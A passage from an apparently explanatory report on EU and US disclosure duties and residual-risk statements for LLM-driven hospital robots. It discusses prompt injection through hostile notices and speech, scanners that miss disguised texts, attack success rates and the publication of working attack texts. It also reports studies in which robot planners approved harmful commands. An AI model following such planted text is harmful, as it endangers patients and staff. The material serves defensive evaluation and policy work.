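| 13 | Give deployers instructions that include the tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Yes |
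| 15 | Resist attempts to manipulate the system, and declare its accuracy metrics | Provider | Yes |
| 25 | Agree in writing what information a supplier of models or tools will provide | Provider and supplier | No |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep logs, inform workers and report serious incidents | Deployer | No |
| 73 | Report serious incidents to the authority, normally within 15 days | Provider | Yes |

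The list omits Article 26, the main article on deployers. In its original form, Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It also requires deployers to tell the provider and the authority when they have reason to think a system presents a risk. Unless the Commission goes beyond the list, neither duty will apply to a hospital with a high-risk system in a delivery robot. The Commission might not be able to add these duties, because its power is to change the part of the Machinery Regulation on product design and construction.

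The amended Article 25 requires suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. If someone turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also share "known limitations and failure modes", unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. That wording would naturally cover a measured miss rate. Article 25 is omitted for a robot that is only a machine, so its integrator has to get the same information through a contract.

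Other robots stay under the full Act. A surgical robot is a medical device, and the amendment does not change how the Act treats medical devices, so Article 26 will apply to a hospital that uses a high-risk one. It applies from 2 August 2028, or from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients. If a product model was already on the market before the relevant date, the manufacturer can keep selling it without meeting the new rules as long as its design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, that exemption ends in August 2030.

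Ståhl and Romani call the arrangement a two-year limbo and fear that the transferred rules will be weaker. That fear is reasonable, since nobody has seen the delegated acts, and the missing Article 26 gives it some support. But moving machinery did not by itself create the delay. The rules for AI in products were due to apply from August 2027, and the amendment postponed them by a year for every product on the list, including machinery. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, also points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

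Manufacturers can use technical standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Ståhl and Romani accept that this gives some continuity but object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. They are right, so a future standard could contain an excellent method for measuring miss rates without obliging anyone to publish the results.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

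The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including most robots but not medical devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users about the problem and what they can do about it.

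A vulnerability under the Act is a weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit. A planner that obeys notices seems to fit this definition, although lawyers may dispute whether a general property of language models is a flaw in one product. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. Laboratory attack rates, however high, therefore do not trigger a report, and neither does a demonstration on a robot that the researchers own. The manufacturer might have to report an incident in which a visitor diverts the hospital's robot, if the hospital notices and tells the manufacturer.

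From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to give users security information, including foreseeable circumstances that could lead to significant cybersecurity risks. This requirement is broader than the machinery rules because the risk need not be an injury. A manufacturer could satisfy it by warning that hostile text may redirect the robot, again without stating how often this happens. Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act.

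| Text | Position in December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Applies | Ends on 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Main product requirements not yet applicable | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, systems that are high-risk by use | Not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | Not yet applicable | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI rules for machinery | Commission has to adopt them | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
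| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Applies | |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Not yet applicable | 11 December 2027 |

According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

### What European deployers already owe

The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act impose almost no duties on a hospital that only buys and uses a robot. Its current duties come from older workplace safety law. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive, employers must assess risks, inform workers about the risks and the measures against them, and train workers. A directive on work equipment also requires employers to give workers adequate information about foreseeable abnormal situations. Member states implement both directives in national law, and the details vary.

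A nurse who works beside the robot should therefore learn that it can behave unexpectedly and how to stop it. If hostile notices are a foreseeable cause of dangerous behaviour, the hospital ought to tell staff about them too. The directives do not specify a rate or a confidence level. They protect only workers, so patients and visitors must rely on general duties of care under national law.

Large hospitals may also fall under NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important services. Those that do must report significant security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. An attack that stops a whole fleet and leaves wards without medicine could qualify, but one diverted package almost certainly wouldn't. Hospitals therefore don't have to report the small, repeated events that would help most in estimating an attack success rate.

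### The United States

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is voluntary. It has four functions, in which an organisation sets up responsibilities and policies (GOVERN), describes the system's context and possible harms (MAP), tests and tracks the risks (MEASURE), and then decides what to do about them (MANAGE).

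Under MANAGE item 1.4, organisations should document negative residual risks for both downstream acquirers and end users. The item defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks. This definition is wider than the machinery one because it is not limited to injuries, and it mentions the people who should benefit from the documentation. The item does not ask organisations to publish that documentation. "Sum" should not be read as an arithmetic total, because the framework gives no method for adding different kinds of harm, such as a missed dose and a broken ankle. Under another item, in MEASURE, organisations should document risks that they will not or cannot measure. This item may be more useful than 1.4 for a hospital that has never tested its scanner.

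Later NIST work deals with agents directly. In January 2025 its AI safety institute reported tests in which attackers tried to hijack a software agent. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, and the institute recommended accounting for repeated attempts. In January 2026 the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it launched a standards initiative for them. None of this binds a hospital unless a contract, a funding condition or another law requires compliance.

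American workplace law is binding but general. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, but OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specific to robots. Employers must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours, and an inpatient hospitalisation, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They do not have to report attacks that injure no one.

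Disclosure duties under product safety law depend on the kind of robot. Companies that make or sell consumer products, which would include household robots, must promptly tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries connected with medical devices. State liability law gives manufacturers a reason to warn of foreseeable risks even where no regulator requires it, because a missing warning can make a product defective. A court decides afterwards whether the warning was adequate, so a manufacturer cannot know in advance whether "may respond to nearby text" is enough or whether a jury would expect the warning to include the 10% success rate from its test report.

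### How the standards' risk processes run

Standards are voluntary too, unless a law or contract requires them. In the EU, following a harmonised standard gives a manufacturer a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, so not following the standard is expensive.

Under ISO 12100, a designer defines the limits of the machine, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them, repeating the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 10218 applies this process to industrial robots. The robot's manufacturer informs the integrator, who writes the information for the finished installation. ISO 10218 does not cover a delivery robot in a public corridor, so the robot's maker would more likely use ISO 13482, the service-robot standard that SafeGate's templates draw on.

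ISO 14971, for medical devices, is stricter about disclosure. The manufacturer analyses hazards, evaluates and controls each risk, and weighs the overall residual risk against the device's medical benefit. If the overall residual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about significant residual risks in the accompanying documents. It then collects information from use and reopens the analysis if the estimates were wrong. Where nobody can estimate a probability, the manufacturer lists the possible consequences instead. This is an honest way to report the risk from an attacker, but it also lets a manufacturer avoid estimating a miss rate it could have measured.

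Under IEC 62443, an industrial security standard, an organisation divides a system into zones and the connections between them, assesses the risk in each zone, sets a target security level, adds countermeasures and checks whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The four security levels describe the attacker, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources. A robot maker can therefore state which attackers its network protection was built for, which is more than most scanner vendors disclose. The levels don't give the probability that the protection will fail, and the controls deal more with things like access rights and network traffic than with the meaning of text a robot reads on a wall.

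The two AI standards cover how organisations manage risk. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses controls, and has management approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks. It also decides what information users and other interested parties need. An auditor can certify that this process exists, but the certificate does not mean that a particular scanner works. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on setting the context, identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and then monitoring and reporting them, but it contains no requirements that an organisation could be certified against.

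### Whether anyone has to report a miss rate

No text discussed here expressly requires a deployer to report a scanner's miss rate. A manufacturer must tell the deployer about known residual risks, and an employer must tell its workers about risks, both in general terms. This narrow reading is very likely correct for a hospital in December 2026.

The Machinery Regulation's reference to shortcomings of the protective measures could be read more broadly, as requiring manufacturers to tell users how often those measures fail. If a manufacturer relies on a scanner to prevent injuries, the attacks it misses are a shortcoming. Since risk includes probability, a user who learns only that misses are possible has arguably not learned the risk. The best argument against this reading is that the legislators explicitly asked for figures and uncertainties in the rules on noise, a few lines further down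 the same list. Even under the broader reading, the duty falls on the manufacturer, so the hospital would receive a number but would not have to tell anyone else.

The AI Act supports a stronger argument for disclosing a scanner's miss rate, the share of attacks it fails to detect. Article 13 requires providers to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that they have tested and that users can expect. A provider might meet the cybersecurity part by naming a certificate, but Article 15 requires the accuracy metrics themselves. If the scanner is the high-risk system, detecting attacks is its whole task, so its miss rate is a measure of its accuracy. It would be difficult to declare that accuracy honestly while leaving out the miss rate. A provider could still report a single accuracy figure from a test set of mostly harmless texts, on which a scanner that never flags anything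 would score well.

Very few scanners are likely to be high-risk, because a scanner would qualify only if its vendor marketed it as protecting health and safety and it needed outside assessment. For a scanner in a delivery robot, the duty would come from delegated acts that the Commission has until August 2028 to bring into effect. The vendor would have to give the deployer the figure, but the deployer's staff and visitors would have no right to it.

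All these duties depend on what someone knows or could reasonably foresee. A manufacturer that measures a miss rate of 26% has a figure that an authority can request and a court may see, while a competitor that never runs the test has only a general warning in its manual. Testing duties like those in Article 9 reduce the advantage of not testing, but they will also apply only to high-risk systems.

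Consumer and advertising law in the EU and the United States prohibits misleading commercial claims, including those a deployer makes voluntarily. A company that rents out robots and promises that its filter "blocks attacks" may have to defend that claim against its own test results. It is usually lawful to say nothing about the filter, or to report its miss rate and how it was measured.

No law obliges anyone to publish the miss rate, so for now a hospital that wants it should ask for it in the purchase contract. The contract can also require disclosure of the attacks used in the test and notice of any change to the model or scanner. It can permit the hospital to share all of this with staff, which a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent.

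## What a residual risk statement should contain

A residual risk statement is a short document that gives the remaining risk for one robot at one site, with the test details a reader needs to judge the figure. The example below is for the delivery robot, and its figures come from an imagined test of the complete robot. In each campaign, one attacker tries to change one mission with ten texts, revising each after seeing how the robot responded to the last.

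| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Delivery robot, build 14. The build fixes the planner model, prompt, scanner rules, gate policy and interlock settings |
| Channels covered | Printed notices and nearby speech |
| Channels not covered | Falsified range readings, stored memory, web pages, training data |
| Attacker access | Knows the general design and sees the robot's plan and whether it runs; has no login or network access |
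| Attack texts and trials | 1,200 texts in 120 campaigns, 30 campaigns in each of four categories |
| Success at the planner | 66 of 120 campaigns (55%) |
| Success at the motors | 0 of 120 campaigns |
| Upper confidence bound | 2.5% of campaigns at 95% confidence, if campaigns are independent |
| Worst category | Swapped packages: 27 of 30 at the planner, 0 of 30 at the motors (upper bound 9.5%) |
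| False rejections | 6 of 200 ordinary deliveries (3%, upper bound 5.8%) |
| Credit for each layer | The 2.5% relies on scanner, planner and gate together. The gate alone stopped 66 of 66 (upper bound 4.4%). No credit for the interlock |
| Untested conditions | Several robots sharing a planner, languages other than English, attacks meant only to stop the robot |
| Retest | By 31 May 2027, and before any change to the build or the site |

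### What the fields are for

A residual risk statement should specify the environment, the number of attack attempts and the safeguards as well as the model, because the attack success rate depends on all of them. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a coding environment. In a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

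A robot can also gain a channel without new hardware. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a robot planner that can call Google Search. If the hospital used that feature, its robot would read web pages, which tests with notices and speech do not cover. The developer may also restrict where customers can use the planner. The planner's model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses and lists healthcare as an example. The system field should record such limits, because a good test result does not override them.

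A residual risk statement should describe the attacker's access more specifically than "adaptive", because that word can cover quite different tests. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, for example, puts two such tests under one heading about adaptive attackers. In the computer-use test, the attacking program optimised its texts directly against the test cases. In the coding test, it practised on earlier models and then attacked the new ones. The coding test is closer to the case of a visitor who rehearses at home on a similar robot.

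The counts let a reader redo the calculation. A reader who suspects that the gate treats every attack in a category alike can count each category as one trial, which gives four trials instead of 120 and raises the upper bound from 2.5% to 53%.

A residual risk statement should report the attack success rate at both the planner and the motors, so that the hospital knows what it is relying on. Here the planner followed the attacker in more than half of the campaigns, which should concern any technician considering switching the gate off, even for an afternoon. The statement should also define success. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six current models as planners for robot arms and counted an injection as harmful once the robot acted on it. In one simulated run, a message on a tablet asked for a knife to be put in a person's hand, and the run counted as harmful even though the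 robot had only lifted the knife.

An average can hide a weak category. Dorzhiev's filter missed 26% of disguised texts overall, but it missed all four texts in one of the five categories. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chat models tested on 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most attacks and almost all fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks came from attackers who kept revising their attempts.

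The statement should include false rejections because a robot that never moves would block every attack. Zhu and colleagues added gates that judge each task and action from camera images. With these gates, four models controlling a physical arm caused no harm, and each safely completed 11 of 13 tasks. All four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to hand someone a small knife. The 85% success rate alone does not show that both failures involved working close to a person, which matters if the robot must hand packages to a nurse.

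The credit field separates two easily confused bounds. The 2.5% bound applies while the scanner and planner keep stopping their share of attacks. Once somebody finds a text that gets past both, 4.4% is the better figure.

### "Blocks 100% of known attacks"

Dorzhiev's filter would support this claim, since it stopped every attack that used a known pattern. But the claim is nearly circular, because the known patterns are the ones the filter's rules already cover. It also omits the build, the channels and the number of attacks. If a vendor had tried ten known attacks, a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of 26% even for known attacks.

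An honest version would be barely longer: the filter stopped every known pattern tested, let through 5 of 19 disguised texts, and does not check range readings.

Good test results can turn into weak claims when others repeat them. The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rests on zero successes in 129 browser scenarios. The upper bound for that result is 2.3% of scenarios, and it applies to attackers who had ten attempts each against Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended thinking.

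### Testing the build that people will use

Dorzhiev corrected the success rate of disguised attacks from 52.6% to 10.2% because the first test had used a simplified copy of the filter. Ten of 19 texts had succeeded against the copy, compared with two against the deployed filter. Every text in one category had got past the copy, but the deployed filter blocked them all.

This error made the filter look worse than it was. A copy could just as easily contain a rule that the deployed filter lacks, and the hospital would then accept a robot because of protection the robot does not have. The tested build therefore has to match the deployed build, including the prompt, the scanner's rules and the version of any cloud planner. A tester can record a hash of every file and setting, and the robot can check those hashes whenever it starts.

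Careful reports can still leave out a configuration that people use. Anthropic's browser test compares Claude without safeguards to Claude with "auto mode", which combines a scanner on incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The product in the test, Claude Cowork, always runs with safeguards, but some users have only the scanner. Anthropic left out the scanner-only configuration to compare the raw model with its safest setup, so the table has no success rate for those users.

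A robot's residual risk statement should include a dated change log so that corrections stay visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one, which includes revised health results after OpenAI found a misconfigured evaluation. The statement should also keep the counts next to any summary. Dorzhiev, for example, mentions only one persistent weakness in the conclusion, although the results list two successful texts and the omitted text succeeded in all 30 runs.

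### What developers and robot makers report

For software agents, model developers already publish much of what the template requires. Anthropic reports attack success rates for coding, computer use and browsing, per attempt and per scenario, with and without safeguards. The per-attempt and per-scenario rates can differ widely. In coding without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

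Anthropic's section on prompt injection gives no confidence intervals for these rates and does not report how often the safeguards block harmless actions. Anthropic also writes that the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. Checking at different points probably does reduce the overlap in what they miss, but the browser result is for both layers together, so readers cannot tell what each contributed or whether the same attacks defeat both.

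OpenAI reports its tests of indirect prompt injection as the defender's average success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, leaving attacks successful in 0.21% of queries. At that rate, an attacker with 30 independent tries would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI uses a stricter measure, under which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget. The stricter measure would suit a robot better, since an attacker may need only one success.

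Both companies have dropped older injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum. This is reasonable, but a hospital with an older planner loses a way to compare that planner with its replacement.

Outside groups help produce some of these figures. Gray Swan, a security company, built an injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. In Anthropic's results, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some, so the comparison could overstate the competitors' relative resistance to attack. Neither this benchmark nor Anthropic's own injection tests involve a robot.

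Reporting on robots is much less detailed. The Gemini Robotics ER 2 model card contains no injection rate. Google DeepMind refers readers to another model's card for known limitations, and to a launch post and a technical report for safety results. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark that tests whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when it is uncertain. The post also reports progress in detecting nearby people and stopping, but doesn't mention prompt injection.

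Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* lists new jailbreaking techniques as a misuse risk and recommends several layers of protection. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. A hospital would need to know how often each layer fails and how often they all fail together. Injection rates from robot manufacturers are even harder to find.

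The tests by Zhu and colleagues come closest to an outside evaluation of current robot planners. They used 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones, covering several kinds of danger. Without the added gates, harm rates ranged from 9% to 77%. With the gates, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, three of each task. The upper bound on its harm rate is therefore 1.1% counted by run and 3.2% counted by task.

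The physical results are easier to overinterpret. No harm in 13 runs gives an upper bound of 21% on the rate of harm, and only two of those runs involved injection, for which the bound is 78%. Zhu and colleagues report that they kept GPT-6 Luna off the physical arm because it had moved unpredictably, and left Claude Opus 5.5 out of the simulation because of its cost. They also report that their last gate, which checks individual operations during a long movement, covers only opening the gripper and pouring.

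### The call for independent certification

A supplier that writes its own residual risk statement also chooses which attacks to test, and few hospitals could repeat the test. Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Birmingham have called for robust, independent safety certification, as in aviation or medicine. *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (King's College London, 2025) and Lindahl (Carnegie Mellon, 2025) describe their study. Every language model in it approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and the models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Rumaisa Azeem, a co-author, wants AI systems that direct robots near vulnerable people to meet standards "at least as high as those for a new medical device".

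The case for an independent tester is strong, but the comparison with medicine has a practical problem. A drug stays the same after approval, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, so a certificate for a planner could soon be out of date. It would be more practical to certify the gate, the interlock and the test procedure, which change less often, and to repeat the planner tests for every build.

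A certifier would also need different tests. The researchers studied discrimination and harmful instructions, but a model could pass tests for both and still follow a polite notice to Station 103.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Dorzhiev published all the code, data and results, including the attack texts. According to the paper's disclosure note, the work is defensive and every experiment ran in simulation. Anyone can now check the corrected 10.2%, but they can also copy a text that worked in every run and try it on a robot with the same filter.

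Supporters of publishing the attack texts in full can point out that secrecy mostly protects the supplier. Outsiders need to read the attacks to tell whether the supplier chose easy ones. Other hospitals with the same scanner need the texts to test their own robots, and a persistent attacker may well find similar attacks anyway.

The main objection to publishing a working attack text is that attackers can use it immediately, while a hospital may need months to update a robot. Publishing a text that defeats one planner may also expose other planners whose developers have had no warning. Gray Swan's benchmark, for example, consists of 1,130 attacks selected because they transferred well between models.

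Tiered disclosure gives different readers different amounts of detail:

| Tier | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Patients, visitors, staff, journalists | Every field of the statement in plain language, and how to report a problem |
| Customer annex | The hospital's engineers and security staff | Results by category and layer, test method, file hashes, known weaknesses and temporary protections |
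| Regulator file | Authorities and independent testers | Attack texts, scanner rules, test code and raw logs |

This seems the better arrangement for robots, provided the numbers are public. The public summary should include failed categories and untested channels, but not attack texts, scanner rules or patients' details. Signing keys should stay out of every tier. Range readings should be listed as untested even though, as a supplier may object, this tells attackers where to look. Ward staff have no other way to learn of the gap, and an attacker who can already falsify the readings will find it quickly. Delaying disclosure by a few weeks is reasonable if the supplier is actually closing the gap.

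The gate's design can also be public. Chepuri and Srivastava include an attacker who knows the complete policy, because the gate's security should not depend on hiding how it works. If a supplier says that publishing the gate's logic would make the robot unsafe, that suggests the gate relies on secrecy. Detailed reasons for individual refusals can help an attacker, so the robot should record them in the log rather than read them out to people nearby.

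Tiers let a supplier hide a bad result in a file that hardly anyone opens. Using the same counts and bounds in all three tiers makes this harder. The supplier can also publish a hash of the regulator file with the summary, so that nobody can later replace the file without detection. An independent tester should confirm that the summary matches the file.

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure deals with weaknesses that people find after the statement comes out. The finder privately tells those who can fix the problem and agrees on a publication date with them. In software, a common limit is 90 days, which gives a slow supplier a reason to act. For a robot, the finder may have to contact the planner's developer, the scanner's vendor, the integrator and the hospitals that use it.

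A fix for prompt injection may be partial. A new scanner rule may stop only one wording of an attack, while correcting the gate's policy can stop the resulting action however the attack is worded. At the deadline, the finder could publish the category, the success rate, the affected builds and the available protection, but leave the attack text in the regulator file. If attackers are already using the weakness, hospitals need an immediate warning, even if the only advice is to stop the robot from reading signs.

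### Logs that let someone check the statement

After an incident, an investigator needs to reconstruct what each layer received and decided. Chepuri and Srivastava link the gate's records so that later changes show. In simplified notation, the digest of record $i$ is

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ joins two items and $r_i$ is the record itself. The record contains its own number, the mission's identifier, the proposed action, the robot's state, the time, the decision and a digest of the evidence. That evidence includes the mission version, the source of each value, the reason for the decision and the safety gate's verdict. Because every digest depends on the one before it, changing an old record changes all the digests that follow.

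Someone who controls the log could still delete everything and write a new chain. The gate therefore has to sign the latest digest at intervals or send it to a separate service. The interval determines how much recent history could disappear unnoticed. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest that a high-risk robot might do this after every privileged action.

The chain cannot reveal an event that the gate never recorded. Chepuri and Srivastava's proposed test helps find such omissions. A tester puts a unique marker into an untrusted source and follows it through the system. The hospital could post a harmless notice containing an invented word and check that the word appears in the log with the camera as its source.

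A digest can prove that evidence has not changed, but it cannot replace the evidence. The hospital also has to keep:

- the build's hashes, the camera image or transcript, and the scanner's verdict, including verdicts that let a text through
- the planner's proposal and the commands that actually reached the motors
- readings from a sensor that the planner's software cannot alter.

Without the separate sensor, falsified range readings make every stop look justified in the log. Dorzhiev points out that a monitor that only checks whether the planner endorsed each command would also pass those stops.

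These records may contain patients' faces and voices, so the hospital should encrypt them and restrict access. It should keep what it will need for an investigation or to check the statement at the next retest, and delete the rest.

An incident report should identify the build, the channel, the category of attack and the furthest stage it reached. It should also give each layer's decision, the consequences, the number of attempts staff know about, and whether the statement covered those conditions. The hospital also needs totals for deliveries, operating hours and needless stops, because it cannot calculate a rate from incidents alone.

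Suppose the hospital learns of ten campaigns like those in its test, three of which reached the motors. If the true success rate were no higher than the stated 2.5%, three or more successes in ten would happen at most about once in 600 times. Unless failed campaigns went unrecorded, either the statement is wrong or these attackers had some advantage that the testers lacked. Staff are more likely to spot a package at the wrong station than a notice that the robot ignored, and if another 90 campaigns had failed without being recorded, three successes in 100 would be unremarkable.
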